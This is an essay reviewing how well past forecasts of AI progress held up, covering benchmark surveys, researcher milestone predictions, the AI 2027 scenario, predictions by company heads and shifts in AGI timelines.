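Extrapolating benchmark scores in log-odds can substantially change a forecast and improve it, but the result still depends on where the trend line starts. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. The same gain again would give 96% by the end of 2026, close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% in December 2024. Starting from there, the gain during 2025 was only 0.8, and repeating it would give 60%.

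Some forecasters did well on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, who made predictions for 2025 around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
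| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

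The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents expected AI to advance unusually fast, yet they still underestimated what customers would pay for it, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

### What researchers expected

In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander scored the 12 milestones that AI had reached by then or had been forecast to reach. Six came earlier than the median forecast, and the other six came on time, came late or had not yet happened. By his reckoning, the researchers' prediction of 2023 for the essay was exactly right.

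A 2022 survey with the same wording did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median forecasts and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI system called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median researcher expected AI to play that well in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

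Alexander suspects that people partly answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable. If "difficult, but on its way" means seven years, someone asked in 2016 says 2023, and someone asked in 2022 says 2029. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have been accurate partly because progress happened to match the number of years people usually give.

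Researchers were most wrong about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 28 years earlier. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were closer. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant, so a proof in 2026 would be surprising but wouldn't refute the forecast.

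Some forecasts were also too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021 and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. By June 2023 it had done neither. Moving all the respondents' dates earlier because they had predicted progress in mathematics too late would have made these two forecasts less accurate.

### AI 2027 and the company heads

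The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and it later raised this to between 70% and 90%. An event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at the original estimate and 27 to 34 months at the revised one. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

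*AI 2027* has been a successful forecast if judged by revenue, but not if judged by AI's unsupervised work. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues, however, conclude from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's speedup of research is running five months ahead of the scenario.

METR's report also exposed a failure in the group's newer model, which in August had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred in November. A miss that large should reduce anyone's confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of it and gave the remaining 10% to an alternative under which such an acceleration had a 50% chance. Bayes' rule then gives

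confidence in the model = (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 42%

If METR's estimate is right, the forecaster should now think the model is probably wrong. Its forecast was too cautious, but that doesn't make the next date it predicts more reliable.

Several forecasts by company heads have proved too early. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as a miss, along with Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August, the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical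 Olympiad.

This looks much worse than Todd's conclusion that company heads expected progress only slightly too soon, but the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. There are also only five cases, and one of them, Geoffrey Hinton's old claim that radiologists would become obsolete, did not come from the head of an AI company. A harder test will come by early 2027, when, according to Redwood Research, the "powerful AI" that Anthropic forecast to the US government in March 2025 is due.

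### Whether this record applies to AGI

How much the errors people made about benchmarks should change an AGI forecast depends on how much of the forecast wait is for the kind of progress that benchmarks measure. LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years away when the experts gave it. If progress is twice as fast as forecasters expect, halving the wait gives 2038, well inside the five-to-fifteen-year window. But if only 12 of those years were for progress that benchmarks measure, halving just those 12 gives 2044, after the window.

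Early researchers overestimated how much they could infer from one kind of success about others. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. According to Muehlhauser's sources, many of Simon's colleagues also believed that a program able to master chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did not obviously bring general intelligence any closer.

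Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it needs only money and hard work, but not when it needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann Hypothesis, which they guessed would probably not be proved soon because it had gone unproved for so long. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of it that Claude had helped to find, and AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem too. Better models and more computing power can therefore sometimes solve problems that seem to need insight, which weakens confident claims that AGI must wait for a human breakthrough. But learning a job over several months, unlike these two problems, has no exact statement and no strict way to check the result.

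The survey of 421 forecasters is a more direct test of whether accuracy about benchmarks shows who is right about AGI. The results suggest it doesn't, because the people who expected human-level AI before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, with the later group very slightly ahead. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, for example, disagreed mainly about that.

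Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on the subject. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, scientific publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Since then people have underestimated AI revenue, so economic forecasts have been wrong in both directions.

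Commentators still draw opposite lessons from earlier forecasts. Marcus wrote in March 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that projections of imminent AGI had been "widely off the mark". Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* gives a fairer account of the record. He argues that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the transformation of the world that others predicted has not yet happened.

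### Dates that moved out and back

Forecasts of AGI have moved so much that many must have been badly wrong, whatever happens. On the easier of Metaculus's two AGI questions, the forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a language model that mainly confirmed an existing trend. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model that compared the computing power needed for AI with that of the human brain. Its median forecast was 2052. Two years later, her own median was 2040.

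The same thing happened more quickly in 2025 and 2026. Metaculus pushed its forecast date three years further out during 2025, and Hassabis also lengthened his estimate. In 2026, Hassabis and the AI Futures Project both shortened their estimates. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump but reversed his view within months. He attributed the change largely to the model Claude Opus 4.5.

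Changing a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but there is a way to check whether people change theirs too much. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, her uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. For someone who weighs evidence correctly, on average,

sum of squared changes in *p* = fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 50% to 35% during 2025 and then to 60% in 2026. The squared changes add up to 0.085, but her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. She has moved more than eight times as much as that fall would justify. This can happen to a forecaster who updates correctly, if early evidence happens to be misleading. Even when many forecasters do it together, that is weaker evidence of faulty updating than it seems, because they all react to the same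 few models and reports.

Such swings suggest that forecasters have little basis for keeping their dates steady when a new model surprises them. Alexander warns against concluding from bad forecasts that AGI must come later, or that it must come sooner. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates are as open to change as the earlier ones, because a revised estimate from METR could push them later again within weeks.
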